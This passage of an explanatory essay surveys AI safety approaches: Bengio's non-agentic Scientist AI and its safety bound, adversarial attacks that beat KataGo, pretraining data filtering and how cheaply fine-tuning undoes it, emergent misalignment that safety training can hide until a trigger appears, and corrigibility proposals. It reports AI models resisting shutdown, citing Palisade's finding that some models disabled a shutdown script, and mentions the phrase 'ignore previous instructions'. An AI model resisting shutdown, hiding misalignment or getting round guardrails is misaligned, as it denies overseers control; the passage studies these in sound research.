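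Someone or something must then choose which figure to publish. In the bank run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested ignoring consequences when choosing, for example by taking the forecast that commits least about the future, presumably 60%. In the formal paper, the scaffold may use an explicit, audited rule, such as choosing the forecast with the lowest risk of harm. That rule would give 10% and probably save the bank. The system as a whole would then choose some answers for their effects, though by a rule that people wrote and can inspect.

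Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition of consequence-invariance, based on symmetry. It considers two futures that follow from the same past and are interchangeable under the prior, such as a fair coin landing heads or tails tomorrow. Swapping heads and tails throughout a Predictor's questions and answers produces a second Predictor. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats the two Predictors in exactly the same way. A loss that rewarded Predictors for causing heads would fail this test.

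Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect with a marker that moves left or right along a number line, where the published forecast influences the direction. The symmetry requires a Predictor that pushes the marker left at +3 to push it right with equal strength at −3. Such a Predictor cannot steer the marker to +5 from everywhere, because it would have to push right at both +3 and −3. But it can steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. So the protection depends on whether an outcome has a different, equally likely mirror image. Most real harms don't have an obvious one, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how much protection remains in those cases. They also admit that the property would be hard to confirm from a system's answers.

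### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

The exact posterior's predictions are not influenced by any goal, but no real network will match it exactly. The central theorem is about the networks that training produces as it approaches the posterior.

Designers first specify a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of that event by more than *A*<sub>safe</sub> relative to using a system that never answers. The argument applies to harms that require either many errors that fit together or very large errors.

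In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explained the intuition with Go. If only one move in a hundred is good and a player needs a hundred good moves to win, random play succeeds with probability 10<sup>−200</sup>. The formal paper gives a similar example in which the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To severely harm 100 users over 100 critical replies each, it would have to wrongly approve 10,000 replies. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

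The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, and that assumption looks doubtful for neural networks, because one fault can cause thousands of matching errors. For example, a Predictor that underrates every slow psychological harm might approve most of those 10,000 replies without any plan to hurt anyone. Such Predictors may still be rare, but a calculation that assumes independent errors cannot establish how rare they are.

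To state the theorem, Bengio and colleagues group Predictors into narrow bands with similar training loss. They then define two quantities.

*R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks still have their random initial settings.

*C*<sub>bad</sub> is a limit on how many times training can multiply the fraction of dangerous Predictors within a band.

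The bound is

*P*(dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

In the proof, a trained Predictor's chance of being dangerous, given the band it ends up in, is at most the initial fraction for that band times *C*<sub>bad</sub>. Its overall chance is an average over the bands, so it cannot exceed the largest initial fraction times the largest *C*<sub>bad</sub>.

Nobody has measured either quantity. These illustrative numbers show how much the result depends on *C*<sub>bad</sub>:

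| *R*<sub>shell</sub> | *C*<sub>bad</sub> | Upper limit on the chance of a dangerous Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup>, or one in a million |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 10<sup>8</sup> | 0.1, or one in ten |
| 10<sup>−9</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> | 1, which rules out nothing |

The safety result therefore depends on the assumption that training does not make dangerous networks much more likely than they would be in a random draw. Their rarity among random networks gives little assurance, because training can find rare networks. For example, networks that play Go well are extremely rare among random networks, but reinforcement learning finds them by rewarding wins.

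Bengio and colleagues argue that *C*<sub>bad</sub> should be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a Predictor for anything that happens after release, including harm. They accept that some enrichment could still occur by accident if dangerous Predictors share a feature that training favours for other reasons. For example, networks that plan internally might reach a given accuracy sooner than other networks. Training would then produce more planners at that accuracy than chance would, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> would rise if planners are more often dangerous.

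An appendix to the formal paper gives a geometric reason to think the bound could hold despite a good deal of this. Consider a Predictor that answers 10,000 queries, 100 of which matter for some harm. If its errors point in random directions, on average 1% of the total squared error falls on those 100 queries. If causing the harm requires 5% to fall on them, the appendix's formula puts the fraction of dangerous Predictors below 10<sup>−89</sup>. Bengio and colleagues expect accidental enrichment to depend on the number of errors the harm requires rather than the much larger number of possible queries. If training multiplied the fraction by *e*<sup>100</sup>, about 10<sup>43</sup>, the result would still be below 10<sup>−46</sup>.

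These figures depend on the errors being spread randomly. According to the appendix, harmful errors can stop being rare if they lie in directions that barely affect the training loss, because a band then contains many more Predictors that make them. Whether real networks have this weakness is an empirical question.

A simpler result doesn't depend on the assumption about enrichment or on *C*<sub>bad</sub>. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and the guarded system would then be as safe as one that used the posterior itself. Bengio and colleagues had already claimed in 2025 that a Scientist AI becomes safer and more accurate with more computation, whereas current systems tend to become more prone to deception. The simpler result describes a limit that no actual system will reach, and it requires the guardrail to be adequate when it uses the posterior's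 estimates of harm.

### Goals and knowledge that stay hidden

A network trained only for prediction might still contain what researchers call an inner optimiser, a process that pursues a goal. The network could then answer almost every question accurately and misstate the risks only when doing so served that goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of false safety estimates, and the theorem counts any Predictor with that pattern as dangerous, whatever the cause. The Predictor also keeps no memory from one query to the next, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. The lack of memory is a real obstacle, but the rest of the reply depends on the assumption about *C*<sub>bad</sub>. If inner optimisers arise naturally from learning to predict well, training will make them more common.

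In an outside assessment, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven safety techniques against seven general ways they might fail. Working from the 2025 proposal, they judged that the Scientist AI avoids four of these failures. One is deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share people's goals until it can safely act on its own. They reason that this requires agency, which the design is meant to exclude. But they think agency might emerge naturally in any sufficiently capable system, perhaps almost inevitably. They also suggest that a superintelligent chatbot could persuade people to give it more tools.

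Their firmest criticism is about performance, because they expect systems trained this way to be substantially less capable than ordinary language models for the foreseeable future. Developers would then have strong reasons to use something else. The formal paper's reply is partly theoretical. Contextualization adds information to the text and removes none, so a good Predictor could in principle recover everything a language model learns about which word comes next. That shows the information is available, but not that a network can learn it at a competitive cost.

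A system that never acts may also be worse at science. Observations often don't show which of two things causes the other, and researchers usually find out by running an experiment. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that when two theories fit the data equally well, the Scientist AI will average over them without trying to find out which is right. It can still learn from records of other people's experiments, and people, or a scaffold with explicit rules, can use its predictions to choose the next experiment. This keeps the decision to act outside the Predictor, although it may be slower than letting an agent explore.

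A model may also contain information that never appears in its answers. Extracting it is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. The Scientist AI addresses this problem by having the Explainer state the hidden causes in ordinary language and using the Predictor's probabilities for those statements to calculate the answer. Training would penalise a plausible explanation that does not support its conclusion, because it would make these probabilities inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues call this a partial solution, because the network might also hold information in a form that cannot be expressed in words.

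In his 2025 talk, Bengio argued that a partial solution is enough for safety. He imagined using the Predictor to sort statements into true, false and unknown. With enough data and computation, its worst remaining failure would be answering "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth. People could then trust its confident answers and be cautious about the rest. A claim about a future harm is not yet true or false, but people can ask whether the harm's posterior probability is below 1%, which has a definite answer.

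However, the guarantee covers only most of the queries a system will receive. According to the formal paper, any Predictor with finite training may be overconfident about unusual queries. This is a serious gap for a guardrail, because dangerous proposals may well be unusual, especially if an agent or a person is looking for one that the guardrail misjudges.

When asked, Bengio said the hardest part of the programme might be making sure the hidden causes have their intended meaning. The Predictor might come to use "this is safe" to mean something slightly different, such as "a careful person would call this safe". Bengio could not rule out such drift, but his main argument against it is that the same words appear in paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and a wrong meaning would have to fit all of them. Researchers could also compare how the Predictor and an ordinary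 language model use a phrase. That might catch a bizarre reading, but it seems less likely to catch one that human writers share.

### Missing hazards and mislabelled data

An honest posterior can be wrong. Suppose two common drugs are lethal in combination but nobody has recorded a case. The posterior might give a low probability of harm, and the guardrail would then allow a recommendation to take both. Under the theorem, this Predictor would not count as dangerous, because danger is measured with the same posterior, not with the true state of the world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

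The design should help when the data leave a hazard uncertain, because the posterior spreads its probability over the possible explanations, including the harmful ones, and this raises the estimated risk. The system is most exposed to hazards that leave no trace in the data. Human experts have that weakness too, but they can run a test when something looks odd.

The formal paper specifies what contextualization, the labelling method, must achieve but gives no completed algorithm for it. A working version would have to process roughly the same text that companies use to train language models, identify the source of each claim and decide which records count as direct observations. Some of these decisions would be difficult because, for instance, a hospital database may contain both thermometer readings and a doctor's guesses in neighbouring fields.

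When an audience member asked Bengio about attackers who plant false data, he answered that the system would attribute anything uncertain to its source. The Predictor would then treat a planted falsehood as a claim to explain. Attribution should also help against hidden instructions in a document, because the system would record "ignore previous instructions" as something the document says. It doesn't protect against someone who corrupts the labelling program or gets a false measurement accepted as a fact. The formal paper also assumes that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to make an honest posterior cause harm.

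### Scope and experiments

The formal argument covers hidden goals in the Predictor itself, not misuse. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The paper excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also leaves out hostile queries, interactions between several Predictors, and the safety of agents built on top of one, which LawZero is now researching. Designers must still decide which events count as harmful and how much risk to accept.

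The guardrail may block a malicious request if the designers have listed the harm, but the theorem does not cover people who try to get around the guardrail. Fornasiere and colleagues think a safe public version might need only two restrictions. Users could ask questions only in the factual form, and they could not ask what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist in their position would make LSD. Another copy of the system would screen the questions.

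No published experiment since July 2026 has tested a trained Predictor. In late November, LawZero's research page listed a single experimental study, which tested whether existing language models can tell when researchers have disturbed their internal activity. The page omitted the formal paper, so its list may be incomplete. According to Be Giant's November article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

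The formal paper proposes several tests. One would check whether a Predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "someone claimed X" across paraphrases, translations and unfamiliar subjects. Another would retrain an existing language model on contextualized data and compare its honesty and accuracy with those of the original. This would take less computing power than training a new model from scratch, but the model might keep some of the goals it had learned by imitation.

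Testing the safety bound is harder. To estimate *C*<sub>bad</sub>, researchers could compare Predictors with similar losses and see whether anything that influences training, such as the size of the updates, also predicts which are dangerous. To challenge a claim that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small, they could search a narrow band for dangerous Predictors. The search could refute the claim by finding many, but it could not prove the claim by finding none. Random networks almost never predict well, so sampling them would rarely reach the accurate bands that matter most in practice.

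## Can limits on knowledge, scope and action keep an AI controllable?

LawZero wants its system to learn about everything without pursuing any goals. Developers can instead limit what a system knows, which actions it can take, and whether it can continue after people tell it to stop. None of these limits requires the system to have no goals, so in principle they could apply to agents as well as tools.

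### Domains with no way out

KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human and has the clear goal of winning. Yet it is hard to see how it could do anything dangerous to achieve that goal. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how it chooses a move. A neural network takes in the position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses these numbers to explore sequences of moves.

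KataGo searches only over moves in Go and the board positions they lead to. Distracting the opponent or taking over a second computer might well help it win, but its search cannot include either, because the program has no way to represent people or computers. Its training did not reward developing one, because it learned from games against itself, in which only the stones affected the result.

A program that predicts protein structures is more limited still. It takes a sequence of amino acids and returns the positions of the atoms. Its parameters may hold a lot of chemistry, but nothing about laboratories, money or people that it could use to form a wider plan. A person can still use its predictions to cause harm.

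This kind of limit comes from what the program can represent, so it does not weaken as the program improves. For example, running KataGo on a faster computer makes it better only at Go.

Aguirre argues in *Keep The Future Human* that people would lose surprisingly little by relying on such systems. The protein program AlphaFold took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, and biologists found it useful. In his view, physics already has physicists, and they need better tools. He accepts that cures for diseases would arrive later, and considers this a real loss.

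Driving, his own example, seems like a narrow task, but a car can only do it safely if it knows a lot about the world, such as what a child running after a ball is likely to do next. Limiting an AI to one domain therefore hurts its performance much more when the task requires broad knowledge of the world than when the domain is closed, as in Go. Aguirre suggests a compromise in which developers spend half of a computing budget on general training and half on one narrow skill. That would probably make a better driver, but the general training would also give the AI the knowledge of people and computers that KataGo lacks.

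### Controllable but not reliable

KataGo meets the definition of a controllable system. It plays when its operator asks, does nothing except play Go, and stops when told. Reliability is a separate property. A reliable system does its job well even in unusual conditions, including those chosen by an opponent. Wang and Gleave's team showed that KataGo is much less reliable than its playing strength suggests.

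Researchers trained an adversary program by having it play against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could check how the copy would respond to any position. It soon learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result.

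A new adversary, trained against the patched version, exploited a deeper flaw. It gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, and KataGo doesn't detect that the whole ring is about to be captured. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. The adversary loses to amateurs, but human experts have copied its method to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

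Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was already in use, as KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training games. Second, they put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. Third, they trained a strong Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the original type caused the weakness. Each defended program searched 65,536 positions per move against an adversary trained to beat it.

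| Defence | Games lost to the adversary |
|---|---|
| Examples of the ring attack added to training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

The defences helped against attacks the programs had seen before. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier adversaries. But small variations on the ring, which a human would treat as the same trick, were enough to beat it again. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect the programs against new variations too. In their experiment, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

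These defeats at Go involved no loss of control and harmed nobody. They matter for control by design because many designs rely on a program such as a guardrail for safety, and attackers may be able to try repeatedly to get past it. A guardrail can remain fully under its operators' control and still wrongly approve a request that an attacker has spent a week refining.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

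A language model is harder to confine than a Go program, because text can describe anything. Developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests, or try to remove particular knowledge after training. Anyone who downloads the parameters can typically reverse these changes with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried leaving the knowledge out from the start.

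The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained some on all the data and others on a version without biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of sensitive vocabulary. The strict version removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set's documents. For the last stage of training, a gentler version used a small classifier to identify and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation.

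O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions about harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the team saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

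It was also hard to teach the filtered models what had been filtered out. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected by later training could resist. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, the best of those later methods, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

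Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone supplies later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the filtered models could read the relevant abstract, they answered about as well as the unfiltered one. A model with a search tool could find the abstract itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person could use the same tool directly, so the model would add little. This seems right for looking up a fact, but less so when the model is better than its user at combining and applying what it finds. Circuit breaking, which scrambles how a model processes the forbidden subject, prevented the models from using the abstracts. No combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract.

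The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model's parameters private. The company could train one model that lacks the knowledge and give trusted biologists access to a database of the missing material.

### How long does the ignorance last?

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computation to undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, ten thousand training steps, would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, but they expect finding good text to train on to be harder. The set of documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and it deliberately avoids the most dangerous material.

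For specialised biology models, the text may be less of an obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded all viral proteins. The largest models became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and no worse for other proteins, though most of the decline was in a single family of viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time.

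Two groups have looked for ways to keep a model ignorant for longer, using medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons research. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a web page about farming could stay in the data without its sentence on vaccines. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because dangerous models are likely to be large.

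Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered documents and also, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. With a model of about 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold increase, but the larger amount is still only about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training, and anyone able to fine-tune the model could train on that much text.

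Filtering therefore slows a determined attacker but doesn't stop one. It works better against people who have no data or expertise, and for preventing a model from giving dangerous facts unprompted.

How much usefulness a model loses through filtering depends on how cleanly the subject separates from related ones. Rathi and Radford's models lost most of their ability in medicine and a little in biology, but nothing measurable in other sciences. When Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they preserved the useful abilities they tested but removed only about a third of the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge. Computer security looks harder, since finding a flaw takes the same skills whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight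 AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists such intertwined abilities as an open question, along with whether models could work out dangerous capabilities from harmless data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filters make mistakes and can lower the quality of the remaining data.

### Narrow training can have broad effects

Filtering training data appears to work better for removing facts than tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge comes from a few documents, which a filter can find, while a tendency such as rudeness can come from almost anywhere in the data. Tendencies can also spread, since training a general model on one narrow task may change how it behaves everywhere else.

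Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident and reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

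In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect by training models to give bad advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects. A model that had learned to give bad advice about car maintenance answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect. The team also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better.

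After training on just 200 examples of good behaviour, the OpenAI team's test no longer detected any misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues then showed that such training can hide misalignment. They trained models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models passed the usual tests but misbehaved again when instructed to format their answers as Python code.

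Mixing good and bad examples had the same result. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, but never to someone bored on a road trip.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer an explanation that fits these results. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similarly a model represents a test question and the harmful training examples. The closer the two were, the more harmful the model's answer was after training. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. They reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character, because models instructed to play one did not show this pattern.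 The two explanations may be partly compatible, since the toxic pattern found at OpenAI could be stronger for some questions than for others. Developers can therefore partly predict how misalignment will spread. Tests should include questions that resemble the fine-tuning data, because a clean score on general questions is weak evidence of safety.

None of this could happen to KataGo. Training it on bad moves would only make it play Go badly, because it has no other behaviour to change. A language model fine-tuned to write code still knows about medicine, crime and politics, so it does not have the limits of a narrow AI, even though it may look like a narrow product to its customers.

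### A number and a reason to believe it

A developer can leave a system's knowledge alone and restrict what it can do. Aguirre wants such restrictions to come with a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. A small probability can be less reassuring than it sounds. If an agent fails once in a million actions on average, then ten million actions bring an expected

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 failures.

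A popular system might take ten million actions a day. The table shows what lower failure rates would achieve, and how many consecutive tests an engineer would have to run without a failure to be 95% confident of each rate.

| Chance of failure per action | Expected failures in 10 million actions | Chance of at least one failure | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10 | 99.995% | 3 million |
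| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 300 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01 | 1% | 3 billion |

The last two columns assume that failures are independent and that the tests resemble real use. The experiments with Go show that the second assumption can fail badly. KataGo almost never loses to an ordinary human player, but that record is a poor guide to its chances against an opponent who has studied its weaknesses. If a failure depends on an unusual input, an attacker can supply that input every time.

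A mathematical proof avoids both problems, because it covers every input at once. Suppose an AI controls a pump that delivers a drug, and engineers put one line of ordinary code between them:

```
rate = min(requested_rate, 5)
```

The pump will never receive a command above 5 millilitres an hour, whatever the AI requests and however little anyone understands it. The proof takes one step, since the smaller of two numbers cannot exceed either. An engineer would also have to show that the request is always a number, that the chip runs the code correctly and that the AI has no other route to the pump.

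Now suppose the hospital wants a proof that the pump harms no one. A rate of 5 millilitres might kill a patient with failing kidneys, but giving none might kill a patient who needs the drug. For the proof, engineers would need a mathematical description of the patient's body, a definition of harm, and a rule for weighing a treatment's benefits against its harms. Nobody can yet specify these precisely enough for a proof.

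Two well-known proposals try to extend proofs from the first kind of property towards the second. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggest that AI should find both the program and the proof. People would only need to trust a short program that checks the proof, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI can also translate what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about.

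*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into three parts. A world model describes how actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Where a complete proof is impossible, the verifier may instead give an upper bound on the probability of failure. For the pump with the one-line limit, the world model hardly matters. For "harms no one", almost all the difficulty lies in the world model and the specification, because the system could still harm a patient despite a correct proof if its model of the patient is wrong.

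Researchers have made progress on the verifier. In 2009, a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. It has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, but each network had only 300 units. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, so labour is becoming less of an obstacle. But researchers still need to define harm, and they are far from being able to describe a network with billions of parameters exactly.

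For now, it makes more sense to prove things about the code around a model than about the model itself. Aguirre would like governments to fund research on such proofs, and would like existing software to be rewritten so that its security can be verified. These proofs would hold even if the model had learned a bad goal, which is a large advantage over most other methods.

Limits can reduce usefulness. A pump that can never exceed 5 millilitres an hour cannot deliver enough for the rare patient who needs 6. The hospital could let a doctor override the limit, but then the guarantee would depend on the doctor. Limits reduce usefulness more when the task is loosely defined. An assistant that can only send messages from an approved list is easy to verify, but few people would pay for it.

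### Why a goal makes shutdown difficult

A system can resist being switched off only if it favours some outcome and can represent that being switched off would prevent it. A route planner does not resist when the driver closes the app, because the way it scores routes does not depend on whether the app stays open. The Go-playing program KataGo does have a goal, but it cannot represent someone unplugging the computer.

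Suppose a delivery agent scores 1 for completing a delivery. There is a 20% chance that someone will press its stop button first, and disabling the button would take time and lower its score by 0.05. Its expected score is 0.8 if it leaves the button alone and 0.95 if it disables it. An agent that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the button, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

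The obvious remedy is to give the agent a score for stopping when told. If that score is *R*, leaving the button alone is worth

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × *R*.

This beats 0.95 when *R* is above 0.75. But if *R* is above 1, the agent does better by getting someone to press the button than by making the delivery, so *R* has to lie between 0.75 and 1. If the agent lost nothing by disabling the button, only *R* = 1 would work. In a real task the agent's prospects change all the time, so the right value of *R* would too.

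Soares and colleagues studied this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). One method they examined sets the reward for stopping equal to what the agent could expect from carrying on, which makes the agent indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed. But the agent is then also indifferent to whether the button works, so it would take a shortcut that raised its reward by 0.01 even if the shortcut put it out of radio contact. They also wanted any new agents that the agent builds to accept shutdown, and found no method that met all their requirements.

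More recent proposals change what the agent compares:

- In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose making shutdown the agent's only final goal. People would keep control of the button and press it once the work is done. This is the case in which *R* is above 1, and its weakness is the same: the agent might do something alarming to make people switch it off.
- Elliott Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), proposes an agent that has no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time. It only compares plans of equal length. Disabling the button costs the delivery agent 0.05 however long it runs, so it never pays. The shortcut out of radio range might still tempt it, because that saves time at every length.
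- Aran Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), ranks the agent's aims in strict order, with obedience and a working off switch above the task. No saving on a delivery could then justify losing radio contact. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction, and that small errors in learning its aims cause only a small risk of disobedience.

Nayebi's ranking deals best with the delivery example, but its proof assumes the agent has already learned roughly the right aims in the right order. Nobody knows how to confirm that a large neural network has done so. Thornley's idea has the advantage of a training method, which Thornley and colleagues first tried on simple agents in small grid worlds. Resistance to shutdown has already appeared in tests. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that some language models sometimes disabled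 a script that was about to shut them down, so that they could finish a set of maths problems.

Those models could disable the script because they had permission to edit it. A scaffold running on a separate machine that the model cannot alter can stop calling the model at any time, whatever the model's goals are. Engineers could prove a good deal about this kind of off switch, but they would also have to show that the agent has not copied itself elsewhere or left other programs running. They could not prove that people will decide to use the switch, and a persuasive agent might talk them out of it.

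Stopping a route planner or a chatbot does almost no harm. But an agent that halts at once while moving a company's records to a new database may leave them unusable, and a drone that shuts off in flight will fall. Designers of such systems have to specify a safe way to stop and decide how long the agent may keep acting after someone tells it to stop.

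## Will people keep using AI as a tool?

A company that uses a tool-like AI can turn it into an agent whenever that seems worthwhile. Karnofsky doubted that sensible people would do this. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, expected that most would. He argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents get more done because they don't wait for people, and that a system that can act also becomes better at answering questions.

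### What a reviewer costs

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the other parts take up a growing share of the total time. Suppose a job takes ten hours, five of which a person spends checking and approving the AI's proposals. Even if the AI did its share instantly, the job would still take five hours, so the AI could at most double the speed. If review took only one of the ten hours, the job could go up to ten times as fast.

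In general, if review takes a share *r* of the original time and the AI becomes *s* times faster at everything else, then

speed-up = 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*).

| How much faster the AI becomes | Speed-up with 1 hour of review | Speed-up with 5 hours of review | Further speed-up from dropping the 5-hour review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 2.0 | 101 |

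The last column matters most for Branwen's argument. A company that keeps its reviewer gives up a threefold gain with a slow AI but a hundredfold gain with a very fast one, and a competitor may not be willing to give up that much. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a firm could not survive if a person caused half the delay in each trade. He is therefore not surprised that faulty software at Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012.

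Knight Capital's losses are also a reason to keep a reviewer. Suppose a check costs £200 and catches 80% of mistakes, and each mistake costs £5,000. The check pays for itself if the AI gets more than 5% of jobs wrong, because 5% × 80% × £5,000 = £200. If a mistake costs £1 million, that threshold falls to one job in 4,000. So people should stay involved longest where mistakes are expensive. But a company counts only the losses it bears. If its mistakes mostly harm strangers who cannot claim compensation, it will drop the check too early.

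Reviewers can also become less useful as the AI improves. Branwen gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players let the program do most of the work but still won games by choosing well among its suggestions. From about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The players' main job is now to prepare openings.

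Chess suits this argument unusually well because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and the program judges positions better than any person. But an architect's client still knows things about the house they want that a design program doesn't.

### Does acting make a system better at answering?

Branwen's other argument, which he considers more important, is that a system that chooses what to compute, read and test can learn more than one limited to the data it is given.

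Suppose a laboratory knows only that an alloy melts between 0 and 1,024 °C, and wants to find its melting point to within one degree. Researchers who must fix the list of tests in advance need about a thousand, one for each degree. If they can instead choose each test after seeing the last result, they can start at 512 °C and halve the remaining range each time, which takes only ten tests because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. Few real problems allow such a large reduction, but Branwen cites studies in which well-chosen experiments were 50% more efficient than simple designs.

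He finds the same advantage at every level of AI. A network can focus on the informative part of an image or spend longer on a hard question. If it has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, it can select more photographs of cats to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, because it could then explore positions that no human game contained.

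But most of these choices have no effect outside the computer. A route planner that spends longer on a difficult junction is still a tool. AlphaGo's practice games were simulations, and the finished program can display a move for a person to play. In the melting-point example, the halving rule is one line of code, and a person can carry out all ten tests. Branwen uses "agent" more broadly than most people who worry about agents, so much of his evidence is compatible with leaving real actions to people.

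The argument is stronger when the information has to come from the outside world. A chemist who must approve ten thousand experiments one by one will slow the research, just as the reviewer slowed the ten-hour job.

Branwen adds what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can do anything a tool can do. If *T* is the set of things a tool could do and *A* the set of things an agent could do, then *T* is contained in *A*, and

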